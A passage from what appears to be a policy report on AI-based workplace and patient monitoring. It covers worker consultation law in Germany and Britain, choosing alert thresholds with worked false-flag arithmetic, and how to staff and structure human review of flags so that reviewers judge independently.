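In a consultation, the employer must also listen to workers. Workers can change the outcome if they persuade the employer. It is easier to persuade an employer that a scanner wrongly counts equipment faults as idleness than to change its mind about how many idle minutes deserve a warning.

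Negotiation aims at a written agreement, so representatives can bargain. They might accept cameras in lorries in return for a promise that managers won't use the footage in appraisals. How much they get depends on what happens if the talks fail. An employer that can go ahead without an agreement needs to offer little, unless it fears a strike or a loss of trust. The argument that nobody should have sole power over the metric therefore supports at least negotiation, preferably with some consequence for failing to agree.

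A veto can keep a system out altogether. In Austria, control systems that affect human dignity need the works council's consent, and using one without it is illegal, according to Eurofound's *Austria* (2023). Systems that violate dignity are unlawful even if the council consents. Its veto therefore covers systems that affect dignity without violating it, and the employer and the council may well disagree about which those are. Representatives can also misuse a veto, for instance by blocking a useful fatigue alarm to get a better pay offer.

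Computer Weekly's *Workplace monitoring needs worker consent, says select committee* reports that a British parliamentary committee recommended in August 2023 that employers monitor people through connected devices only after consulting them and with their consent. The committee seems to have wanted each worker to have a veto. This is probably weaker in practice than a works council's rights, because an employee who needs the job can rarely refuse. A council can refuse on everyone's behalf, so no worker has to face the manager alone.

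### Joint decisions in Germany

German law gives works councils something close to a veto but provides a way to resolve deadlock. A works council is a body, separate from any union, that employees elect to represent them in their workplace. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives it a right of co-determination, or joint decision, over "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees" (Federal Ministry of Justice translation). German courts apply this to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer bought it for, so a warehouse scanner would qualify even if its main purpose were to track stock. The law firm Covington therefore advises employers, in *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), to reach agreement with the works council before they introduce any AI that could monitor staff.

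Consultation should start while the employer is still planning. Section 90 requires the employer to inform the works council about planned working procedures, including the use of AI, and to consult it early enough for objections to influence the plans. The council can then call in an expert. It would normally have to show that it needs one, but since a 2021 reform the Act has treated expert advice as necessary whenever the council has to assess AI. The employer pays, but the two sides still have to agree on the details, presumably including the fee.

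If the negotiations succeed, they produce a written works agreement that binds the employer directly. Individual workers can't sign away their rights under it unless the council agrees, which protects them from pressure to make an exception.

If the negotiations fail, either side can turn to a conciliation committee. The employer and the council appoint equal numbers of members, and both must accept the independent chair. If they can't agree on one, the labour court appoints the chair. The chair doesn't take part in the first vote. If that vote is tied, the committee discusses the matter further and votes again with the chair, whose vote breaks any second tie. The committee must consider the interests of both the business and the employees, and its decision takes the place of an agreement. Either side then has two weeks to complain to the labour court that the committee exceeded its powers.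 The employer pays the costs, and the council may not organise a strike over the dispute.

A works council therefore can't keep a lawful system out if the chair sides with the employer, but the employer can't introduce it alone either. Both have reasons to settle. The employer wants to avoid the delay and expense, and the council risks a decision that permits more monitoring than a compromise would.

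An employer that goes ahead without an agreement may have to switch the system off. Covington warns that a works council can ask the labour court for an injunction to stop the rollout or suspend a system already in use. A court may also find that employees did not have to follow instructions based on the system. These rights apply even to a system introduced before the council existed. In matters like monitoring, where the committee can impose a settlement, an expired agreement stays in force until a new one replaces it.

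The council has more power over rules than over individual cases. The employer needs its approval for general assessment criteria and for guidelines on selecting people for dismissal, and the two decide bonus rates jointly. The council has only a right to be consulted about a particular dismissal, usually with a week to object, but a dismissal without that consultation is void. This division is roughly right for monitoring, since representatives can judge a general rule better than what happened at one workstation.

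Many German workers have no works council. Employees in private companies with at least five eligible staff may elect one but do not have to, as Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act* explains. Some of the workers most closely managed by software may be unable to elect one. In March 2025, the regional labour court in Cologne held that a delivery area without established local management could not have its own council, and that instructions from an app did not count as management. Simmons & Simmons' *No works council election for app/AI organisations* describes a consistent trend in such cases, including a 2024 ruling in Schleswig-Holstein. On this reasoning, a company that replaces its local managers with an app may also remove the basis for a local works council.

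The German rules may change soon. The governing coalition wants to help employers introduce AI faster and expects employers' associations and unions to propose how. Employers want to restrict and speed up works councils' involvement in certain cases so that they can act more freely in crises and restructurings, according to dpa-AFX's *Arbeitgeber* (2026). The metalworkers' union IG Metall has rejected this, according to dpa-AFX's *IG Metall* (2026). *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the national federations of employers and unions agreed on a joint position on AI's economic opportunities but not on the role of co-determination.

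### Three options for Britain

British employers have to consult staff about monitoring only in limited circumstances, such as some health and safety matters. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised that proposals to introduce surveillance technology would "at a minimum" be subject to consultation and negotiation, with a view to agreement with unions or elected staff representatives. The TUC (2026), the federation of British unions, quotes this pledge in its response to the government's consultation.

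The consultation, which ran from 8 July to 30 September 2026, asked about three options. Option A is a statutory code of practice. Nobody could sue an employer just for breaking it, for example by logging workers' keystrokes without explanation. But if a worker won another claim, such as unfair dismissal, an employment tribunal could adjust the compensation by up to 25% if the employer had unreasonably ignored the code.

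Option B would create a legal duty to consult and negotiate before introducing monitoring technology or significantly changing it, while option C would provide guidance with no legal force. Only option B would fulfil the pledge, but the government says it has no settled preference and might still do nothing.

Even option B would give British workers less influence than a German works council has. The employer would have to negotiate "with a view to agreement", as it must before collective redundancies, but could proceed without reaching one. The government suggests that penalties might focus on the failure to follow the procedure and not stop the use of the technology. An employer in a hurry might accept such a penalty rather than consult. But the government also asks whether employers should need agreement in some high-risk cases, and whether they should have to suspend a system until they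 have consulted properly. Either requirement would greatly strengthen the duty to consult.

The government also proposes eight principles of good practice, which would apply under any of the options. One is that employers should engage with workers or their representatives when they introduce monitoring technology or rely on it for significant decisions. Another concerns human oversight. If a system flags somebody for poor performance, a manager should look at the context before acting, and the worker should have a clear way to request a review. Employers could also agree regular dates with staff to check whether the system still works and is still needed. These principles are sensible, but employers could ignore them under option C.

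The government's main worries about option B are that monitoring technology would be hard to define in law, that small firms lack the staff to run consultations, and that delays would discourage employers from adopting useful tools. In Pinsent Masons' *‘Consult first’ duty considered for use of employee monitoring tech*, the lawyer Stephanie Lees confirms that consulting European works councils can take a long time, because employers face extensive questions about data protection and workers' rights. But she expects most employers that adopt this technology to be doing an impact assessment already. The assessment and the consultation should raise many of the same questions, so an employer that can't answer them quickly may not be ready to buy. The worry about small firms is more serious, and a shorter procedure for low-risk tools might help.

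The government has not announced a decision. At the end of October, CWU, which strongly supports option B, said that ministers had not indicated a preference and that it expected businesses to oppose the option. On 3 December, *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools* (Hodge, 2026) still described the matter as under consideration.

### What an agreement should settle

Whatever the law requires, a deployer and its representatives need to write down what they have agreed. A monitoring agreement should cover at least these points:

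- Purpose. The wording should be narrow enough to exclude other uses. "Preventing collisions caused by fatigue" does this, while "improving driver performance" would allow almost anything.
- Excluded data. This might include sound in the cab, breaks, messages to a union representative and anything recorded off duty. The agreement should also say when the deployer will delete the rest.
- Thresholds. Representatives need a say in later changes as well as the initial values. Otherwise an employer could agree to a 30-minute limit and reduce it to 20 a month later.
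- Discipline. The agreement should say whether a flag may lead to discipline at all and, if so, what other evidence a manager needs.
- The pilot. Nobody should face discipline because of a system on trial. The two sides should decide beforehand what results would end the project, since it is easy to explain away bad results after spending money on a system.
- Review dates. Before each review, the deployer should share figures such as the number of flags and how many of them reviewers cancelled. If the agreement lapses unless both sides renew it, the deployer has a reason to turn up.
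- Suspension. Somebody other than the manager who bought the system should have the power to pause it, for example when false flags exceed an agreed level. For a fatigue alarm, it would be safer to keep the sound in the cab and pause only the reports to the office.

The clause on discipline is likely to be the hardest to negotiate, and employers and unions have drafted it in different ways. The 2023 national agreement between the delivery company UPS and the Teamsters, a US union, bars UPS from filming its drivers with inward-facing cameras. An older clause in their agreements lets UPS collect location data, but the company may not dismiss a driver for a first offence based only on that data, unless the driver was dishonest.

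Each approach has a drawback. Without a camera facing the driver, UPS may miss some signs of drowsiness, and the exception for dishonesty can lead to disputes about what a driver intended. But drivers can see whether there is a camera, so a ban on recording is much easier for them to verify than a rule about what a manager may look at before deciding whom to discipline.

BT's engineers gave their views on the software for assigning repair jobs while it was being designed, when its rules were still easy to change. If they had been consulted only once it was finished, they could only have asked for exceptions. Still, organisations are more likely to publicise successful consultations than failed ones. The CWU, whose members include BT engineers, describes its experience of workplace surveillance as overwhelmingly negative. It accepts that some tools are useful, such as alerts about hazards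 at a worker's location, but regards them as exceptions. The union's experience isn't representative either, because it hears mostly from members with complaints.

### Whether consultation improves outcomes

Plenty of evidence links consultation with good outcomes, but much less shows that one causes the other. In 2022, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed about 5,300 workers and 2,000 firms in finance and manufacturing across seven countries. Workers whose employers consulted staff or their representatives about new technology were more likely to say that AI had improved their performance and working conditions.

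An employer that consults its staff probably also trains them better, pays them more and buys better software. Any of these could explain the result. Workers who like their employer may also give more positive answers to every question, including the one about consultation. The survey covered AI at work in general, much of which doesn't involve monitoring.

The UK government relies on weaker evidence. It cites research by the polling company Gallup in which business units in the top half for employee engagement had more than double the chance of success of those in the bottom half. Engagement here mostly means how committed people feel to their work, not whether anyone consulted them about monitoring. Success may also make people feel more committed.

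Studies that compare similar firms with and without worker representation, or look at what happened when the law changed, can come closer to measuring an effect. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022) reviewed such research on works councils and workers' seats on company boards. It concluded that the effects on workers and firms were zero or small and positive. One explanation it gives is that these laws give workers little real authority. The findings count against both the expectation that a works council will transform a company and the fear that joint decisions will ruin it.

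These outcomes include wages and productivity, but not false flags or unfair warnings. A works council could make monitoring much fairer without any visible effect on profits. An employer with many sites could test this by consulting staff at a randomly chosen half of them, then introducing the same system at every site and comparing how many flags turned out to be wrong. Until somebody does this, the case for consultation rests mainly on workers' knowledge of the job and their claim to a share of the power.

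### How consultation fails

The most common complaint is that employers don't really consult at all. In a 2020 survey cited by the TUC, more than 70% of 7,500 members of the British union Prospect had "no confidence" in how their employer involved them in decisions about technology. People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, but the figure is high even allowing for that. Consulting staff after signing the contract may make things worse, because staff who see that their answers can't affect the decision will be less willing to give any next time.

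Representatives may also have rights they don't know how to use. Eurofound's *Works councils oppose electronic surveillance*, an older report on Austria, found that employees and works councils did not make full use of the country's extensive rules, often because they lacked expertise. Representatives who have a veto but can't tell what a system does may judge it by how reasonable the vendor's presentation sounds, and so approve a harmful system or reject a harmless one.

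Germany's right to an expert is a good remedy, but an expert who arrives after the specification is complete can only comment on it. *Der mitbestimmte Algorithmus*, from the union-linked Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, presents a project that would bring representatives in earlier, through a moderated discussion of what the system should do. The project also proposes checklists and a plan for when co-determination should take place, which treats software that assists people differently from software to which they delegate decisions. KI-Campus' online course *KI & Mitbestimmung* teaches representatives who need the basics how AI works and what rights they have, and has them draft a works agreement with help from AI.

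Even well-trained representatives in one company can't do much about a product that a vendor sells to thousands. Klengel (2026), who directs a labour law institute at the same foundation, argues in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* that works councils are doing their best but that standards above company level will become indispensable. Such standards would especially help small firms, where neither side has the time to examine a model.

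### People without a representative

Contractors, patients and pupils usually have no representative who can be consulted for them. Contractors may work beside employees under the same cameras, yet the works council or union may not represent them. German law narrows this gap slightly by requiring employers to tell the works council about people who work there without an employment contract and the tasks they do. The UK government acknowledges that monitoring often heavily affects platform workers, who find it hard to join a union or choose representatives because their work is scattered. It has asked whether its proposed duty should cover them. In the meantime, a deployer can invite contractors and agency staff to vote for the representatives who will negotiate over a system that monitors them too.

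Data protection law provides a starting point for consulting patients and pupils. When an organisation in the EU or UK carries out an impact assessment, the GDPR requires it to seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate". This wording gives the organisation wide discretion to decide against consulting them.

A hospital that plans to buy sepsis software can consult people who have had sepsis and relatives who sat with them, since it doesn't know who its future patients will be. They may raise matters that clinicians overlook, such as whether a worried relative should be able to trigger the same check as an alert. But survivors willing to join a panel are likely to be healthier and more confident than the average patient, and the hospital can't ask patients who died what staff missed.

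Parents, and often an elected board, can speak for pupils, but parents and children don't always want the same thing. A parent frightened of a shooting may welcome thousands of cameras, while a teenager may worry more about what happens when the software makes a mistake. In Baltimore County, police handcuffed a student after such a mistake. A district buying this software should hear from pupils separately, including those from groups that the police stop most often.

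One practical substitute is a panel drawn by lottery from the people who will be monitored, so that the deployer can't choose only people who agree with it. The deployer would pay the members for their time and provide them with an independent expert. The panel would publish its advice before the purchase, and the deployer would have to answer it in writing. A panel of patients or pupils could still only advise, because it can't strike, go to a labour court or refuse its consent. A hospital or school that wants to offer more can commit in advance not to buy a system that the panel rejects.

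## Setting the alert threshold and staffing the review

Representatives who have won a say over the alert threshold still need to know what moving it would do. A vendor might tell them that its camera catches 90% of drivers who use a phone and wrongly flags only 3% of the rest. Even at those rates, most of the camera's flags could be false.

### A firm with 1,000 drivers

In an invented example, a haulage firm's cameras watch 1,000 drivers who each work 20 shifts a month. Drivers use a phone in 1% of the 20,000 shifts, or 200. The cameras flag 180 of these (90%) and miss 20. They also wrongly flag 3% of the other 19,800 shifts, or 594. Of the 774 flags, only about 23% are correct.

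The reason is the base rate, meaning how common the behaviour is. Shifts without phone use outnumber shifts with it by 99 to one, so even a low error rate among them produces many false flags. If drivers used a phone in 5% of shifts, 61% of the same camera's flags would be right. If the cameras halved phone use, from 1% of shifts to 0.5%, 13% would be right. A manager who had learned to believe one flag in four would then believe too many, even though the camera had not changed.

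Overall accuracy hides all this. The camera classifies 97% of shifts correctly, but a camera that never flagged anybody would score 99%.

Drivers would average about seven false flags a year. If the errors fell at random and the firm dismissed drivers after three unchecked flags, it would lose nearly all of them within a year. In practice, the errors probably cluster, so a driver who vapes at the wheel might get dozens of false flags while a colleague gets none.

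The firm can raise the threshold so that the camera flags a shift only on stronger evidence. Suppose it then catches 70% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other shifts.

| Each month | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases caught | 180 | 140 |
| Real cases missed | 20 | 60 |
| False flags | 594 | 198 |
| Share of flags that are right | 23% | 41% |
| Review time at ten minutes a flag | 129 hours | 56 hours |

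### What a missed case is worth

The lower threshold catches 40 more real cases a month but adds 396 false flags and 73 hours of review. That is about ten false flags and nearly two hours of review for each additional case.

Many people would accept those ten false flags to stop a lorry driver from texting if each wrongly flagged driver got a short phone call and an apology. The false flags are much harder to defend if some of those drivers get a written warning.

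*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people check AI-assisted work, gives a formula that separates the factual part of this choice from the rest. Applied to the camera, it sets how many times likelier the evidence must be if the driver used a phone than if the driver did not:

β = (innocent shifts ÷ shifts with phone use) × (value of leaving an innocent driver alone + cost of a false flag) ÷ (value of catching a real case + cost of missing one)

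The firm can measure the first term, which is 99 here. The other terms are judgements about how much each outcome matters, and data on the camera cannot supply them. An engineer who picks a threshold makes those judgements, perhaps without noticing.

A firm that leaves the vendor's default alert threshold in place has still chosen a threshold. Hospitals face the same choice with the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) report in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that the vendor recommends a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation, and that each health system then chooses its own. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied four US health systems and found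 that catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at one and 37 at another. Each system had tuned the model to its own patients, which may explain part of the gap, but a hospital still can't safely copy its neighbour's threshold.

Missed cases and false alerts also harm different people in different settings. A patient can suffer from both, since missed sepsis can kill and a false alert can lead to unnecessary tests and antibiotics. In the haulage firm, false alerts harm drivers, while missed cases endanger both drivers and other road users. The firm pays for the review and for some of the crashes. If it chose the threshold alone, it might pick whatever its budget allows, whereas drivers choosing alone might pick one that hardly ever flags anybody.

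The firm and the drivers' representatives should therefore agree on the threshold, with somebody responsible for road safety representing other road users. The vendor should supply a table like the one above, using data from the firm's own vehicles. Individual reviewers should not set their own thresholds, because a driver's chance of a warning would then depend on who was on duty.

The firm can also avoid part of the dilemma by using two thresholds. A beep in the cab does an innocent driver little harm, so it can sound on weak evidence, while the camera sends a clip to the office only when the evidence is strong.

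### Two reviewers

The camera's errors matter less if a reviewer catches them. Suppose one reviewer at the invented firm, using the lower threshold, confirms 90% of true flags and 20% of false ones, making 162 correct findings and 119 wrong ones. A second reviewer defers more to the camera, showing the automation bias that experiments have documented, and confirms 98% of true flags and 80% of false ones. This reviewer makes 176 correct findings and 475 wrong ones. Only 27% of these findings are correct, barely more than the 23% of the camera's flags that were correct before review.

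Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, describes such reviewers with two numbers. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the reviewer can tell true flags from false ones. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the reviewer wants before confirming. The formulas are:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

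Here "hits" is the share of true flags that the reviewer confirms, and "false alarms" is the share of false flags that the reviewer confirms. The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. For the first reviewer, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.2) is −0.84:

d′ = 1.28 − (−0.84) = 2.12

c = −½ (1.28 − 0.84) = −0.22

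For the deferential reviewer, z(0.98) is 2.05 and z(0.8) is 0.84:

d′ = 2.05 − 0.84 = 1.21

c = −½ (2.05 + 0.84) = −1.45

A d′ of 0 means the reviewer confirms true and false flags equally often. At 2.12, true flags look on average about two standard deviations more convincing to the first reviewer than false ones do. At 1.21, the two kinds overlap much more. A c of 0 means the reviewer is as likely to confirm a false flag as to reject a true one. A negative c means the reviewer leans towards confirming flags, slightly at −0.22 and very strongly at −1.45.

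The deferential reviewer therefore confirms flags too readily and is also worse than the first reviewer at telling them apart. These problems need different remedies. Better evidence, such as a longer clip, might help this reviewer tell flags apart as well as the first reviewer does. If the readiness to confirm stayed the same, the wrong findings would then fall from 475 to about 386. Most would remain because they come from that readiness.

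Even the first reviewer is arguably too ready to confirm. The formula for β applies to reviewers too, but among the cases the camera flags, false flags outnumber true ones by only 3.3 to one. Under the theory's usual assumptions, the first reviewer is behaving as if rejecting a true flag were about five times as bad as confirming a false one. For the deferential reviewer, the ratio is about 19. A reviewer with the first one's sensitivity who thought the two errors equally bad would confirm 69% of true flags and 5% of false ones, leaving 124 right findings and 31 wrong ones. If a finding can lead to someone losing their job, that seems a better place to start than the first reviewer's 162 right and 119 wrong.

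A firm that measured only its reviewers' accuracy could miss these differences. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that the design of an AI aid can change how much evidence people demand without changing their overall performance. Suppose two reviewers each see 100 true and 100 false flags. One confirms 90 of the true flags and 30 of the false ones, and the other confirms 70 and 10. Both are right 80% of the time, and their d′ is the same, but the first is three times as likely to find a falsely flagged driver at fault.

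The firm can calculate either number only if it knows which flags were true, and everyday records rarely show that. The theory also assumes that the evidence for true and false flags follows bell curves of equal width, which may not hold for real footage. The theory is still a better guide than the confirmation rate alone, because a high rate could mean either that a reviewer trusts the camera too much or that they happened to receive more true flags.

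### False alerts from sepsis models and road cameras

Real systems can do as badly as the invented camera, and some do worse. Wong and colleagues evaluated the second version of the Epic sepsis model, which 731 hospitals were using in August 2025, on 227,091 hospital encounters. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients the model flagged went on to develop sepsis. The first version did worse, at 7% to 14%.

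Those percentages count patients, but nurses have to deal with alerts, and one patient can set off many. A hospital would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within the next 12 hours. Tuttle and colleagues found a similar gap in 31,951 hospitalisations at a Boston hospital network, using the vendor's suggested threshold and a version of the model without local tuning. They found six false alerts for every true one when they counted patients, and 24 when they counted predictions. A deployer who asks a vendor what share of flags are right should also ask whether that share is based on patients or on individual alerts or predictions.

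Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for some hours. Wong and colleagues recommend this, and calculated that an eight-hour silence would greatly reduce the number of alerts without making them more accurate. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting, the model's ability to rank patients by risk fell almost to chance. They suspect that an early false alert often silenced a later one that would have come just before the sepsis. The haulage firm would run the same risk if it muted a camera for the rest of the shift after the camera misidentified a vape as a phone.

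The best recent figures for road monitoring come from cameras that police and governments use on the general public. Queensland's cameras look for phone use and missing seatbelts. According to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025), the AI made 208.4 million assessments in 2024 and passed 2.7 million to the vendor's staff. The staff sent 137,000 to the state revenue office, where two people looked at each one, and the state issued 114,000 fines. About 5% of the cases the AI passed on also passed the first human check, and 83% of those led to a fine.

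The Queensland Audit Office explains that the large number of reviews lets people check more of the AI's assessments while its accuracy improves, so the 5% does not show that the AI is poor. The state can set a low threshold because it pays for enough people to review the results. The figures don't show how many offences the AI wrongly filtered out.

Athens seems to have had too few reviewers. The motoring site Carscoops reports leaked figures from a pilot in April and May 2026, when AI cameras generated about 13,000 citations and officers reviewed 5,500. They rejected 3,800 speeding citations because Greek law did not yet allow fines based on average speed. Of the other 1,700, they upheld 400, or 24%. The software had mistaken dark objects for phones and flagged empty seats for not wearing a seatbelt. The Greek transport ministry instead reports 2,453 confirmed citations between late March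 and late May and only 52 successful objections. Both accounts could be partly true, since drivers receive fewer wrong citations to object to when officers have already rejected thousands.

A system that works elsewhere can also perform badly under local conditions. Police in Roseville, California, found that their licence-plate cameras had misread the plate in 71% of 1,427 flags for stolen or wanted vehicles, TechSpot reports. The vendor blamed the town's unusual camera setup. Even if that is right, the police needed to know how well the cameras worked in that setup.

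A low threshold may still be right for sepsis. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study of another alert system, TREWS, covering 6,877 patients with sepsis in five hospitals. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The study did not randomize response times, so the patients who got quick responses may have differed in other ways. But if quick confirmation caused even part of the difference, a hospital should accept many false alerts to get that benefit, provided its staff still respond to the true ones.

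### Alarm fatigue

Staff who get too many false or useless alerts may stop responding, which researchers call alarm fatigue. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of alerting. Thirty found mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. Some staff ignored alarms, including ones that could have meant a patient was deteriorating, and some hospitals switched alarms off because earlier experience with them had exhausted the nurses.

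In interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians often cited sepsis alerts as unhelpful, and they rarely found these alerts accurate or learned anything new from them. Timing also matters. A participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart "with a very specific goal" and having no interest in an alert about something else.

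The number of alerts that arrive together seems to matter too. In *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness*, Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues (2026) analysed 66,634 alerts that suggested gentler diabetes treatment for older patients. When other alerts appeared during the same visit, the odds that the doctor acted were 31.6% lower. This figure is only a rough guide to what would happen with a sepsis model, because these alerts followed simple rules and did not monitor anybody, and visits with many alerts may have involved more complicated patients.

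Alarm fatigue looks like the opposite of automation bias, because the reviewer rejects flags too readily rather than accepting them too readily. In signal detection terms, alarm fatigue raises the response criterion, c, and automation bias lowers it. An overloaded reviewer could start rejecting or accepting flags too readily, probably depending on which takes less effort. A nurse who finds it easier to dismiss alerts would miss sick patients, and a manager who finds it easier to approve disciplinary warnings would punish innocent workers.

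Drivers do not always tire of alerts. IIHS, a US road safety institute, surveyed owners of Subaru cars with a camera that warns distracted drivers. Most saw safety benefits, and only 4% had turned the system off in their settings, mainly because it annoyed them or gave too many alerts. Drivers apparently considered some correct alerts false because they had misunderstood what the camera was meant to detect. These drivers owned their cars and could switch the camera off. Lorry drivers whose employer sees the alerts may be less tolerant.

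### When the staffing comes first

A deployer should work out how long a proper review takes, multiply by the expected number of flags and hire accordingly. At the invented firm, the lower threshold would require 129 hours of review a month, which is most of one person's job. If an hour costs the firm £25, review costs £3,225 a month, or a little over £3 per driver. The firm should add time for holidays and busy weeks.

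Organisations often set the reviewer's hours first, and the number of flags then determines how long each review can take. Suppose the firm decides that a transport manager can spare 40 hours a month. With 774 flags, that leaves 3.1 minutes for each. If the firm hires another 500 drivers and gives the manager no more time, the time per flag falls to 2.1 minutes. Nobody has decided that two minutes is enough to judge whether a driver broke the rules.

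A manager who is short of time is unlikely to cut every part of the review equally. Suppose a full review takes two minutes to watch the clip, three to check the vehicle's records and five to speak to the driver. With only three minutes, the manager can watch the clip and perhaps glance at a record, but can't speak to the driver, who might have explained that the object in the clip was a sandwich and not a phone. The manager is then mostly looking again at the evidence that triggered the alert.

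In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person, displaying each pair for two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw the verdict of a simulated face recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again. They relied on the system more when they had less time. Its advice made them more accurate at every display time, but on average they still did worse than the system alone, and their accuracy fell when the system was wrong.

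Participants were not significantly more likely to endorse the system's errors when they had less time. That is mildly reassuring, but each person saw only two errors at each speed, too few to detect anything but a large effect. The experiment also left out the steps a hurried manager would probably skip first, such as checking records or phoning someone.

If the manager at the haulage firm refuses to hurry, a backlog builds up instead. Forty hours is enough for 240 proper reviews, which leaves 534 flags unreviewed every month at the lower threshold. If these lapse and the manager picks which flags to review at random, about 56 of the 240 would be real cases. At the higher threshold, the manager would get through most of the 338 flags, and about 99 of those reviewed would be real. The manager would therefore find far less phone use with the lower threshold, even though it flags more of it,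 because most of the month would be spent on false flags.

The firm could have the manager start with the flags backed by the strongest camera evidence, but that amounts to raising the threshold without telling anyone. Raising it openly would be more honest. Another option is a quick first check that can only discard flags, similar to the one the vendor's staff provide in Queensland. If one minute per flag were enough to discard half the false flags and almost none of the true ones, the total would fall from 129 hours to about 92.

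Whatever the firm chooses, flags that nobody has reviewed by a fixed date should lapse. Otherwise a backlog gives managers a reason to approve flags in bulk, or leaves unexamined accusations on drivers' files. Some real phone use will then go unpunished, but a driver can still get the beep in the cab at the time, when it is most likely to prevent a crash.

Having enough hours does not guarantee a good review. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that people who oversee a system need the power to change something, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and the right intentions. Self-control here includes the ability to keep paying attention, which dull work can make impossible. Someone who watches clips of drivers for seven hours a day may have ten minutes for each clip and still stop paying attention. Splitting the 129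 hours among several people who also do other work would probably be better than giving them all to one person.

Somebody also has to look at the flags as a group. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish between correcting single outputs and "systemic oversight", in which people use results from many cases to recalibrate or redesign the system. A reviewer who cancels forty flags about vapes corrects each output, but similar flags will keep coming unless the reviewer can report the pattern to someone with the power to change the threshold or retrain the camera. In Queensland, the revenue office passes its feedback to the transport department, which shares it with the vendor.

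## Arranging the review so that the reviewer judges independently

A reviewer who has ten minutes for every clip may still simply accept the AI system's judgement. Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight that can help explain why: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They add that anyone with power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. An organisation therefore can't fairly blame reviewers for a false flag if it never gave them the power to cancel it or the records they needed to judge it.

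### What the organisation has to supply

Causal power is the ability to change what happens. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a procedure in which nobody acts on the reviewer's objections. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a report by the EU's data protection supervisor, gives the example of the British exams regulator Ofqual. In 2020, Ofqual's grading algorithm gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. In monitoring, the organisation should let the reviewer cancel a flag and everything that depends on it, such as a pending warning or an entry on the person's file.

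Epistemic access means knowing enough about the case and the system to recognise a mistake and correct it. An organisation can open the underlying records to reviewers, tell them about the system's known faults and give them a way to reach the monitored person. It may also have to hire reviewers with professional knowledge, since somebody without medical training can't judge whether a sepsis alert makes sense.

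Tiredness and boredom can undermine self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it out. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was watching a television show. US investigators criticised both the driver's distraction and Uber's design, which did too little to keep the driver's attention on the road. Breaks, varied work and a limit on the number of cases help reviewers stay attentive.

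Fitting intentions are the hardest to ensure because nobody can order a reviewer to care, but an organisation can remove incentives to approve flags carelessly. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax data and issued debt notices automatically. According to the European Union report, staff could in theory override the notices, but many processed them without proper review because performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

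Sterz and colleagues also describe role conflicts, such as when a recruiter has to pick the best candidates while correcting unfairness in the system that ranks them. A shift manager who is responsible for a warehouse's output has a similar conflict when reviewing flags about slow workers. Someone outside that manager's chain of command would be a better reviewer, even if they know less about the work.

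### Judging the case before seeing the flag

Researchers have proposed many ways to make reviewers less deferential. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which nobody's job or health was at stake, so an organisation should treat the results as reasons to try a measure, not as proof that it will work.

Because a flag can influence how people read the evidence, the reviewer could record a view before seeing the flag. A transport manager, for example, would watch the clip and write down what the driver was holding before learning that the camera had reported a phone. Some hospitals encourage radiologists to work this way. If the reviewer also records a view afterwards, the organisation can see how often the system changes reviewers' minds.

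Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the AI's advice can still be misled by it. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* first judged each sample alone, but they sometimes gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Judging first also takes extra time, which rules it out for urgent alerts.

Independent judgement is also difficult in monitoring because reviewers usually see a case only when the system has flagged it. A manager who opens a queue of suspected phone use already knows what the camera flagged. The firm could hide the type of flag and mix in unflagged clips. For the invented haulage firm with 774 flags a month, adding one unflagged clip for every four flags would mean about 194 more clips, or six and a half hours of viewing at two minutes each. That workload is manageable, but the drivers' representatives might reasonably object to managers watching footage of drivers whom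 nobody suspects.

### Evidence from outside the system

A simpler rule is that nobody may confirm a flag without at least one piece of evidence that the system did not supply. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), which studied whether people can check the answers of an AI model that knows more than they do, supports this rule indirectly. It reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone, and concluded that the people probably did well partly because they knew things the model didn't.

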